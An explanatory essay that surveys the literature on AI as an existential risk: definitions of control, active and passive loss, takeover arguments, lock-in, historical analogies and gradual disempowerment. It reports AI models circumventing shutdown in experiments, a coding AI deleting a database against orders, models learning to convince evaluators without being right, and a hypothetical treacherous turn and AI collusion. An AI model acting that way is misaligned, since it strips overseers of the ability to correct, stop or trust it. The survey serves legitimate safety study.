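# AI as an existential risk: can humanity keep control of the systems it depends on?

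## What existential risk, critical systems and control mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could otherwise become. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts are familiar candidates. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer one, though the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener already feared that people might not stay in charge of very capable machines. In 2023 several hundred AI researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Other experts find such outcomes implausible. One way to frame the disagreement is whether people can keep control, over decades, of the systems their survival and self-government depend on: food, energy, weapons, money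 and the state.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), which applies it to risks that are both global and "terminal". For a single person, Bostrom's terminal outcomes include death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison. For a whole people, they include genocide and permanent enslavement. From the beginning, therefore, the concept included survival without freedom. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) describes existential risk as the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential, which could happen in three ways: humanity could die out, civilisation could collapse and never recover, or people could live on in a world that has gone badly wrong and that they can never put right. Hilary Greaves surveys the possible definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and finds that extinction is a useful concept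 but does not cover all the cases of interest.

Permanence separates these outcomes from ordinary disasters, even enormous ones. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people, and Europe recovered.

With AI, the third outcome usually takes the form of permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any real influence over the direction of civilisation. This would be harder to detect than extinction or collapse, which would show up in population figures and harvests. A disempowered humanity might be numerous and well fed but unable to change course. Loss of control is one possible cause of the other two outcomes, whereas in disempowerment it is the harm itself. Anyone arguing that AI could or could not cause disempowerment therefore needs to explain what control is and what would count as losing it.

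### Critical systems and how their failure spreads

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024; first published 2018) breaks a global catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that the threat pushes past its safe limits, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to prevent or mitigate either. The paper defines a critical system as one that, if disturbed beyond a certain limit, could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. In an asteroid impact, for example, humanity lacks the means to deflect the asteroid, dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight ruins the food supply.

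The method shows what different kinds of disasters have in common. A super-eruption and a nuclear war would also dim the sun, so a way of producing food without sunlight would help against all three. The paper's eight sample scenarios also include AI used as a weapon.

An electricity grid managed by AI is a different case because the AI is part of the critical system. On a national grid, AI might forecast demand, decide which power stations run, and switch lines in and out. If the supply fails, so do water pumps, hospitals, refrigeration and payments. But a blackout in one country, however long, is not a global catastrophe. *Globally Critical Infrastructure* (2025) uses the term in its title only for systems whose loss would cripple many countries across several regions, so a single national grid does not qualify.

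Shared software might spread the damage between continents, even though no power grid spans the world. If operators on several continents ran the same AI model, one flaw or attack could reach them all at about the same time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review that a large group of experts wrote for governments, calls such a model a single point of failure. It adds that nobody has an established method for predicting how such failures would spread.

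Avin and colleagues also look for failures of prevention in individuals, in institutions and between states. On the grid, these might be engineers who no longer practise manual operation, a regulator that also has the job of promoting the technology (as Japan's nuclear regulator did before the Fukushima accident), and the lack of an international body that knows which grids use which model.

None of this makes the cascade likely, because links between sectors do not by themselves show that a failure will spread through them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what normally stops a cascade: redundant infrastructure, emergency institutions, technical expertise, alternative suppliers and fallback procedures. The same paper points out that permanent disempowerment need not begin with a local incident. The 2018 classification does not cover disempowerment, since it defines critical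 systems only in terms of survival. A grid could deliver power without interruption while the people who depend on it had no say in how it ran. For the question of AI and control, then, a critical system is one whose failure *or capture* would threaten human survival or self-government.

### What being in control requires

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that most writers on loss of control do not establish what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a desired state of the world. This definition starts from what people want and leaves open what they can make machines do. Winning the lottery is possible but does not count as control, because nobody can do it reliably. The sunrise does not count either, because it happens whether or not anyone acts.

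The "entity" is whoever sets the goal, which may be a person, a company, a state or humanity as a whole. The "system" is whatever the entity uses to reach the goal. Chin and colleagues write this as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which returns "yes" if goal *g* is plausible and system *s* can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of *g* if it has at least one such *s* available. It can therefore be in control of one goal but not another, and a description of control has to include who has it and at what level.

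They say control requires four things. For the grid, the entity could be the government, and the system could be the power stations, the AI and the human staff.

The government must be able to set goals and change them. It may want cheap power this year and, after a bad winter, prefer reliable power at a higher price. A deadlocked parliament cannot set the goal in the first place. A failure that is harder to notice occurs when the government can still choose a new goal but nobody left on the staff knows how to change the AI's priorities, so the AI keeps pursuing the old goal efficiently.

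Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Sensing fails if the instruments are wrong, too coarse or too slow. It also fails for the human operators if all they know about the grid comes from a summary that the AI writes. Deciding fails when several hundred alarms arrive together and the operators freeze. Acting fails when a breaker jams or the right order arrives ten minutes late.

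The system also needs enough capacity to handle outside disturbances. Chin and colleagues take this from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs responses to match the disturbances it faces. They distinguish what a system *can* do from what it *will* do. A grid may have enough reserve plants for a blizzard and still black out because its settings never let them run at full power. AI can reduce human capacity, as when a utility dismisses the crews who could have run the grid by hand, and it can add disturbances, as when attackers use it to probe the network faster than defenders can respond.

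Finally, the parts of a system must work toward the same goals as the whole. An AI told to minimize recorded outages may do best by cutting off districts with poor meters, where outages may go unrecorded. Two regional systems may each hold back power that the other needs. Tighter rules would help with both problems, but they would also limit what each system can do in an emergency. Chin and colleagues regard this trade-off between alignment and capacity as common wherever one body acts through others, and no single balance is right for all conditions.

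None of these failures requires an AI to end up running anything. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption is enough. Their examples include courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals swamped with fake submissions. A court in that position can no longer do its job reliably, even though nobody has taken control of it. Conversely, a town with its own generators and wells can keep control of what it most cares about while having no influence over the AI on the national grid.

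Some theorists object to this broad notion of control because they deny that anyone controls a complex society. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system, never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that the recommended alternative, watching how a system works and shaping its conditions, is close to what they call control. That seems right for a ministry or a company, but less convincing for humanity as a whole, which has few means of setting a common goal and so arguably has less control to lose than talk of "losing" it implies. The definition also covers so much that a coma patient and a hung parliament have both lost control under it. The framework helps explain how control fails but is of much less use in judging which failures are grave or permanent.

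Safety engineers take a similar view of accidents in an approach called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats a plant or an airline as a set of controllers that keep a process within safe limits, and an accident happens when that control fails. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to AI. Its main attraction is that it covers accidents in which every component, including the AI, works exactly as its designers intended but the system as a whole gradually becomes unsafe.

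In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied this to a generic AI company that lets AI write its internal code. In public documents, they found a named authority for expanding an AI system's deployment but none for narrowing it. They also flagged a 30-minute monitoring delay, which may be too long for software that acts in seconds. Companies may well have unpublished arrangements, and Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts could draw the control structure differently. The analysis can show where problems might arise, but not how likely they are.

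### Four definitions of losing control

Policy documents mostly use "loss of control" more narrowly than Chin and colleagues do, to mean losing control of AI systems. Their definitions still differ in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models able to do many kinds of task, refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible".

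In one incident, a coding AI wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, note that this would be a loss of control under a literal reading of the European code, because the user could not reliably direct the system. It would not be one under the 2025 report's definition, because people easily regained control. Stix and colleagues doubt that the code's drafters meant to include such cases, since the code classes loss of control among risks with a significant impact on the whole European market.

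The safety report's earlier wording, "no clear path", describes what people know at the time, whereas the 2026 wording, "extremely costly or impossible", describes the situation itself and separates two cases that call for different responses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme for emergencies on that separation, and adds that the impossible cases need not end in extinction but could leave humanity marginalised indefinitely. The 2026 sense is the useful one for existential risk, so loss of control here means a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very hard or impossible.

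Stix and colleagues' own answer, in a playbook for policymakers, is a scale with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. The result is three categories:

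| Category | What it covers | Concrete scenarios found |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm, easy to contain; below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US national risk assessment | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but containable | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, notably human extinction | 4 |

The deleted database is a Deviation, which Stix and colleagues do not yet count as loss of control. If an AI locked operators out of the grid for a month, until engineers replaced its servers, that would be a Bounded loss of control.

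The categories are useful, but the plot behind them is weaker than it looks. Stix and colleagues could not estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, which puts every scenario on the diagonal. The chart therefore cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but permanent. They also exclude human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain for their method. Yet a chart with separate estimates for the two axes could represent permanent disempowerment. A world in which people live comfortably but can never again change course would have high persistence and, in dollars, possibly low severity.

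### Active and passive loss

Humans can lose control in two ways, which the 2025 safety report calls active and passive. In active loss, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. On the grid, the AI might feed operators false readings while copying itself to computers they could not reach.

Such a scenario supposes an AI agent: a system that pursues a goal over many steps, making plans, using software tools and handing work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. A program that only advises an operator has far fewer openings. It also supposes a reason for the behaviour. Somebody might instruct the agent to resist control. The more common concern is that the agent is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. ("Goal" here describes a pattern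 in behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness.)

Misalignment can arise when developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment described in the 2026 report, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without improving the answers. Misalignment can also arise when a system draws the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the original spot.

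The 2026 report gives three conditions for a loss of control. The AI must be misaligned, it must be capable of undermining control, and people must have deployed it where it can do so. The third condition depends on how critical the system is, what the AI can reach, and what it is allowed to do. A power grid is among the most critical systems, but its owners decide whether the AI may operate switches or only recommend that someone else operate them.

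People can lose control passively, without any AI misbehaving. They delegate important decisions to AI, and then the decisions become too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee, or people trust the results and stop checking. The 2025 report connects this with automation bias, the well-documented tendency to rely too readily on automated recommendations, and with competition, which can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose to. For example, if an AI runs the grid for twenty years and does everything its owners ask, the last engineers who could run the network by hand may retire, and the owners may scrap the manual equipment to save money. When such handovers happen across the economy and the state, researchers call the result gradual disempowerment.

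Active and passive loss of control can also combine, since an AI that turned out to be misaligned after those twenty years would meet much less resistance than on its first day. Researchers have studied passive loss much less than active loss. The 2025 report describes work on it as particularly limited, and the 2026 chapter on loss of control and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) both cover only the active kind.

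## Arguments that an AI takeover could not be undone

People have lost power to conquerors and dictators many times, and they have often won it back. Some philosophers and AI researchers expect an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power over humanity's critical systems against human wishes, to be different. Their argument has three premises:

1. A capable, misaligned AI would have reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, almost whatever its goals were.
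2. Such an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough for its holder to dominate the world.
3. With that advantage, it could remove every means by which people might reverse the takeover.

The argument comes mainly from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Others divide it differently. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, uses four premises to conclude that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and Joe Carlsmith assigns probabilities to a chain of six premises. An AI could have the motive and the means to take over but still rule for only thirty years, so permanence needs a separate argument.

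### Why an AI might resist shutdown

Bostrom holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable AI might pursue almost any aim. But very different aims call for the same means, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes Bostrom's thesis that such means are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Suppose a utility tells an AI to minimise outages on a power grid. The AI cannot do that after somebody switches it off, and more computing power would improve its forecasts. If somebody gave it a different goal, outages would probably rise, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. It could therefore resist being switched off or given a new goal without fearing death or wanting to rule.

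In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates different claims. Power may be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it, and an agent may pursue some power without pursuing nearly enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might have a similar mixture of goals.

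A misaligned AI would not necessarily be dangerous. One that valued green tea slightly too much would be harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that nothing could outweigh it. Thorstad finds no failure that severe in the published examples, many of which involve very simple systems. For example, one agent, rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, put a bucket over its head. He expects language models to do better because they understand moral instructions. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because an AI with dangerous goals could give the same answer. Thorstad accepts that such an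 AI would be unlikely to announce its plans.

Other researchers have looked for a proof. Thornstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can affect its own off switch. If the agent leaves the button alone, somebody will press it with probability *g*. The agent can lower this probability to *f* by trying to prevent the pressing, or raise it to *h* by pressing the button itself. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, that it plans by working backwards from its later choices, and that it cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing.

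The argument depends heavily on the assumption about interference. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk but drops it when he asks. The dog's preference depends on whether somebody has made a request. An AI might have similar preferences and shut down when asked, even if it expected to achieve more by staying on. Whether developers can reliably train such preferences into a very capable system is an open engineering question that the theorem does not answer.

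Some AI models have resisted shutdown in experiments. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad points out that nothing serious was at stake in the task, and that most of the thirteen models showed little resistance. However, all three resistant models date from 2025, and their behaviour is a poor guide to that of much more capable systems.

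The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises a more general doubt, arguing that an agent with randomly chosen desires would have only a bias towards such choices. *The Veto Variable* treats the human power to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goals are. It accepts that this gives the AI an incentive, but that we cannot predict the AI's behaviour without knowing how large the disadvantage is. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He adds that the claim may predict little, because we often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim better predicts the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, so its predictive value depends heavily on whether any AI could get that close.

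### How one AI could get ahead of everyone else

In Bostrom's account, an AI that is good at AI research could improve itself, and the improved version would be even better at research. The leading system might then pull far ahead before anyone could copy it. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on the book, calls this the first mover thesis.

Bostrom argues that an AI heading for domination might give people no visible reason to stop it. He imagines decades in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, engineers fix the faults, and everyone learns from good data that smarter systems are safer. A research team then tests a far more general AI in a closed environment. It behaves well, and better as it grows more capable, so the team releases it. But an AI with unwanted goals would also behave well while it was weak, since bad behaviour would get it shut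 down or retrained. It would stop cooperating once it was strong enough to overcome human opposition, a change Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

An AI could turn against its sponsor without having plotted to do so from the beginning. If its goal were to make the sponsor happy, it might give good advice and earn money for years, until it became capable enough to find that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. An AI could also turn without trying to preserve itself, since it might accept its own shutdown if it expected the engineers to give the next system the same goal.

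If Bostrom is right, good test results are weak evidence of what a much stronger system would do. That also makes his claim difficult to refute, since good behaviour fits it as well as bad. The claim can still be tested in one way, because it implies that weaker systems should try to deceive people, and do it badly, long before an AI could deceive everyone. Developers who caught them would have some warning, but the faster capabilities grew, the shorter that warning would be.

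In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered how large a lead an AI project would need, using the example of a project with a budget of a billion dollars. If it became 10,000 times as productive, it would still account for only a modest fraction of world output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. Leading AI companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year, so by the same arithmetic they would reach the same scale by becoming hundreds of times as productive, rather than 10,000 times. Christiano also thought a government was more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to be overpowered by it. He agreed with Bostrom about very rapid and unexpected change. If AI research suddenly became the resource that mattered most, a company with 0.01% of the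 world's resources might then hold 90%. Without such a jump, he saw little reason in 2014 to treat AI as exceptional.

Christiano was answering another participant, who had argued that an AI would not need to outproduce the world if it could steal from it or get control of the main armies. The group also debated whether the United States could have dominated the world in 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons. One member thought it could have, by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing vast territory and much of its army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The United States did not try, and its monopoly ended in 1949, so even an enormous technological lead can end without being used to gain control.

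If several AI systems have similar power, none of them may be able to take over. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, suggests that people could ally with some AIs against others, and that even weaker systems under human control would narrow the gap in power. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed in 2007 that people and AIs live under a common constitution, with AIs monitoring one another because people would be too slow. Such monitoring fails if the AIs collude. Whether they would depends partly on two factors Bales mentions, which are whether people have anything to offer an AI ally and whether AIs can make firmer agreements with each other than with humans. Copies of a single model would be poor monitors because they would share the same goals and blind spots. Even a stable balance of power among AIs would protect people only from rule by one of them, and the AIs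 might still settle the important decisions among themselves.

### What people would lose

Bales questions the step from AI gaining power to people losing it, which most discussions skip. Power can mean the ability to do things, and one party can gain that without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer while patients become healthier. Instrumental convergence concerns this kind of power. But nobody can illegitimately hold power *over* others without disempowering someone. Bales distinguishes three forms that human disempowerment could take.

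AI systems dominate people when they exercise illegitimate power over them, for example by forcing them to work. Bales thinks this would make sense for an AI only if it were strong enough to overpower people but still weak enough to need their labour or fear their resistance. He calls this range a Goldilocks zone. The zone may not exist, or an AI might pass through it and then have no use for human subjects. Force would also have to work better than trade. Countries often buy what they could try to seize, because war harms even the winner.

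Incapacitation means people lose the ability to build decent lives, with enough food, shelter and company. An AI could cause this without controlling anybody, by taking the land, energy and materials people need. It would have little reason to do so if its goals were narrow, such as giving advice on one share purchase within the next minute. The danger comes from goals with no limit in time or scale, such as making as much money as possible forever. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether developers will build systems with such goals, or training will produce them by accident.

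Bales's remaining category, disenfranchisement, is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchised people could still live comfortably. In one of his examples, people keep most of the Earth and run a flourishing society on it while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. The AIs might leave the Earth alone because they care slightly about people, or because people have weapons destructive enough to make an attack not worthwhile. Disenfranchisement that never ended would amount to permanent disempowerment, although Bales leaves open whether the galactic case would count.

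He concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly likely if AI systems become far more capable than people and pursue goals without limit. He finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and is sceptical of a takeover.

### Why AI rule might outlast human rule

An AI that had taken over could establish what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a "single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls major matters such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify. A superintelligent machine might rule so lightly that people hardly noticed it from day to day. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that some kind of singleton will eventually form, and that it might then be stable for ever.

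No human government has come close to permanent rule. Governments usually end through the death of rulers, trouble over the succession, revolt, rivals or changing values, and an AI would be far more exposed to some of these than to others.

Death and succession are the easiest for an AI to escape of the things that end dictatorships. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for more than thirty-five years and picked Juan Carlos as his successor, but after Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos helped to bring in democracy. An AI can run on many computers at once, so the destruction of one data centre need not end its rule. An exact copy would also have the same goals as the original, while no dictator can be sure that an heir will share his.

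An AI ruler would find it hard to escape the threat of revolt. Revolts succeed largely because rulers depend on other people. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides and Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days. An AI with its own robots in place of soldiers, miners and repair crews would be safe from mutinies and strikes. But it would have to be self-sufficient, able to maintain and expand itself without human labour, and no such AI exists. Until one does, an AI ruler would depend on people's cooperation much as Ceaușescu did, though it might be better at obtaining it.

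Bostrom lists several ways in which rivals limit the damage when an ordinary state goes wrong: competitors overtake or invade it, its people emigrate, foreign inventions spread to it, and the example of better-run societies encourages reform. A singleton would have no neighbours, so its rivals would have to arise inside it, perhaps among its own copies.

Rulers also change their minds, or their successors do. Soviet leaders sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep communist governments in power. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev sent none, and those governments fell. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), the most detailed work on permanence, examines whether an AI could avoid that kind of change. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Lock-in is a state of affairs that, once established,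 lasts for a very long time or forever. *What is lock-in* reports a definition by Riedel under which an AGI singleton whose values do not change has locked those values in.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution that relied on AI systems could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it had the power to defend itself. Computers can copy information exactly, so backups in many places, together with codes that detect and repair errors, could preserve a detailed statement of the institution's goals almost indefinitely. The institution could compare its working AI systems with stored originals and replace any that had drifted. If it became possible to simulate human brains, it could even keep the minds of its founders and consult them about new questions.

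That is a claim about what AGI would make technically possible, and no institution of the kind has run for even a year. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest points of his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is far more thorough, but two difficulties remain.

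Storing a goal exactly does not determine how anyone will apply it. The original text of the United States Constitution survives word for word from 1787, but judges have changed their reading of it many times. An AI ruling for centuries would meet situations that its original goals did not cover. It could ask a stored copy of its original self for guidance, but the answer might depend on how it framed the question.

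A ruling AI would face its own alignment problem. To build a more capable successor, it would have to make sure that the successor shared its goals, which its human developers had failed to do. It might be better at this than they were. Or it might stop improving, since it would have no rivals to keep up with. Error correction would then preserve its original flaws along with everything else, and a single unforeseen problem could disable every copy.

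Such failures might end the AI's rule without returning control to people. After two centuries, people could regain control only if some had survived and still knew how to run systems such as power grids. An AI that held a decisive advantage for only a few months could still kill everyone before breaking down. The long-term stability of AI rule therefore matters mainly for outcomes in which people survive.

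### Small forces that conquered empires

History offers some support for the idea that a small newcomer might quickly overpower a much larger society. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three cases from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and two years later he had defeated an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had around a thousand European troops, and by 1513 he had carried out most of a plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

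Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with only moderately better technology and cunning can sometimes conquer large parts of the world, even if it has little local knowledge and its members fight each other. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. He commanded about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies in the final assault on the Aztec capital, and the Spanish later betrayed those allies. An AI takeover might similarly look like a war between human factions, one of which had AI advisers that ended up in charge.

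Readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and started a civil war before Pizarro arrived, and by one estimate it killed 60% to 90% of the population within a few years. In Africa, where people had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans, Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his lesson might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. He later said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed. Afonso is his best evidence, since plague played no part in that campaign and some of the enemies had more cannons than the Portuguese. But Afonso captured ports without overthrowing the empires behind them.

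The evidence itself has problems. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spanish accounts presented the conquest as a just war and the Aztecs as childlike. Kokotajlo's explanation relies partly on the superior cunning of the Spanish, which is what such witnesses would exaggerate. He also says the conquistadors had few failures to weigh against their successes. But Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander sent to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida, and four of them survived.

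None of the three conquests was permanent. Mexico became independent in 1821, three hundred years after the Aztec capital fell, and Peru followed within a few years. Portugal lost Hormuz in 1622, Malacca in 1641 and Goa in 1961. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* adds the Norman knights, who ruled richer and more populous societies thanks to a modest military edge. In England their descendants married into the local population and adopted its language. These cases support the idea that a small force could gain a decisive advantage, but count against the idea that it would keep that advantage. They do not show that the losers recovered what they had lost, since independence did not restore the Aztec state or bring back the millions who had died.

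### Other species and base rates

Bostrom compares humanity to gorillas, which are stronger than people but whose fate now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do. He expects humanity to be in the same position relative to a superintelligence. Carlsmith has pointed out that greater intelligence doesn't always give one species this power over another. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, but the fate of mice has never depended on chimpanzees.

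In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff turns such comparisons into numbers. Good forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a group of similar events, and then adjust it for the case at hand. Nobody has observed the arrival of superhuman AI, so he uses several groups that it might loosely belong to. The table gives his weighted averages for the first fifty years.

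| Comparison | Implied chance of human extinction | Implied share of resources or influence going to AI |
|---|---|---|
| A new species much more capable than the rest | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening or transformative | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| Consumer products with serious defects | 2.3% | not estimated |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | not estimated |
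| Governments and corporations | not estimated | 20% |

Across all the comparisons, Freitas-Groff's estimates average roughly 0.03% to 4% for extinction by 2070 and 16% to 26% for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control. The second range is not a probability of takeover. He counts AI control as takeover even where it leaves people better off, so permanent disempowerment should be less likely than those figures suggest.

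The calculation for new species depends heavily on judgement. About half of all species of very large animals died out within some tens of thousands of years of meeting humans, which suggests a risk of 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and the other seven have caused no such extinctions, so the average for a great ape is about 6%. Averaged over 450 species of primate, it is 0.1%. Choosing among these figures requires deciding whether superhuman AI is more like a human or a typical primate, which is the question the base rate was meant to help answer. The arithmetic also appears to contain errors, as the 30.5% for AI systems to date is lower than the smallest estimate that went into it, 34.3%. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and advises against treating it as definitive.

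The fate of other species suggests that an AI takeover could be permanent. Humans hunted mammoths without setting out to exterminate them, and the species never came back. No animal has regained power from humans. But animals did not design humans, inspect their brains or retrain them when they misbehaved, and Freitas-Groff gives people's role in designing AI as a reason his figures may be too high.

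### Power that people regained

Unlike mammoths, many peoples ruled by others have regained their independence. When the United Nations was founded in 1945, some 750 million people, nearly a third of the world's population, lived in territories that depended on colonial powers. Fewer than two million do now. Britain had governed India with a few thousand British officials and a very large number of Indian clerks, policemen and soldiers, and it left in 1947, when it could no longer rely on those Indians or afford to replace them. In 1974, Portuguese army officers tired of fighting colonial wars overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted more than forty years, and Portugal's African colonies were independent by the end of 1975.

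In both cases the rulers needed people who could refuse to obey, and in Portugal the regime's own officers refused. An AI that still relied on human technicians, miners and soldiers would have the same weakness, and the history of decolonisation would be a reasonable guide to how its rule might end. That history is a poor guide to an AI that needed nobody, because no past ruler has been in that position. Neither the fall of empires nor the success of the conquistadors, who needed tens of thousands of allies to take one city, can show whether such an AI's rule would last.

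## Arguments that control could be lost gradually

Some researchers think people could lose control to AI through gradual disempowerment, without a single identifiable event such as a conquest. Companies, voters and officials would hand over one task after another, mostly for sensible reasons, until people had no real say in where civilisation was going. The loss would be permanent if people also lost the means of reversing it along the way.

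### Steering by what can be measured

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, contains an early version of the argument. It distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A police force can count reported crimes, but it cannot easily tell how many crimes it prevented. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob cannot run a similar test to learn whether Alice would help create the society he wants. Machine learning improves by trial and error against a measured score, so Christiano expects it to make institutions much better at reaching measurable goals and only slightly better at reaching the others.

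In this scenario, measurable goals at first match what people want, so fewer reported crimes mean fewer crimes. Later, capable AI systems lower the number of reports by discouraging complaints and hiding failures, because that is the easiest way. Companies make their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors try to use their growing wealth to change the world, but their advisers only convince them that they are succeeding. People notice some of these problems and choose better measures. Eventually that job becomes too complex for them, so they give it to AI, which again works towards something measurable. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Because many people really are getting richer, informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and they may never agree that it is.

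Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and also describes a more violent ending. Training that rewards good performance may favour AI systems that seek influence, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Such systems would stay useful until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack caused more failures than people could recover from. They would then turn against people, in something like Bostrom's treacherous turn. Alternatively, military leaders might issue an order and find that their automated forces ignored it.

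In the comments under Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that the post had left readers thinking no robot army would ever take over. Christiano agreed that one would, perhaps within about a year of the slow stage. He had concentrated on that stage because it contained "the last moments where we could have actually done something to avoid doom". Shulman doubted that the slow stage would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano's scenario therefore supports a gradual route into an AI takeover better than it supports a permanent decline without one. Christiano also thought people would more likely than not avoid catastrophe.

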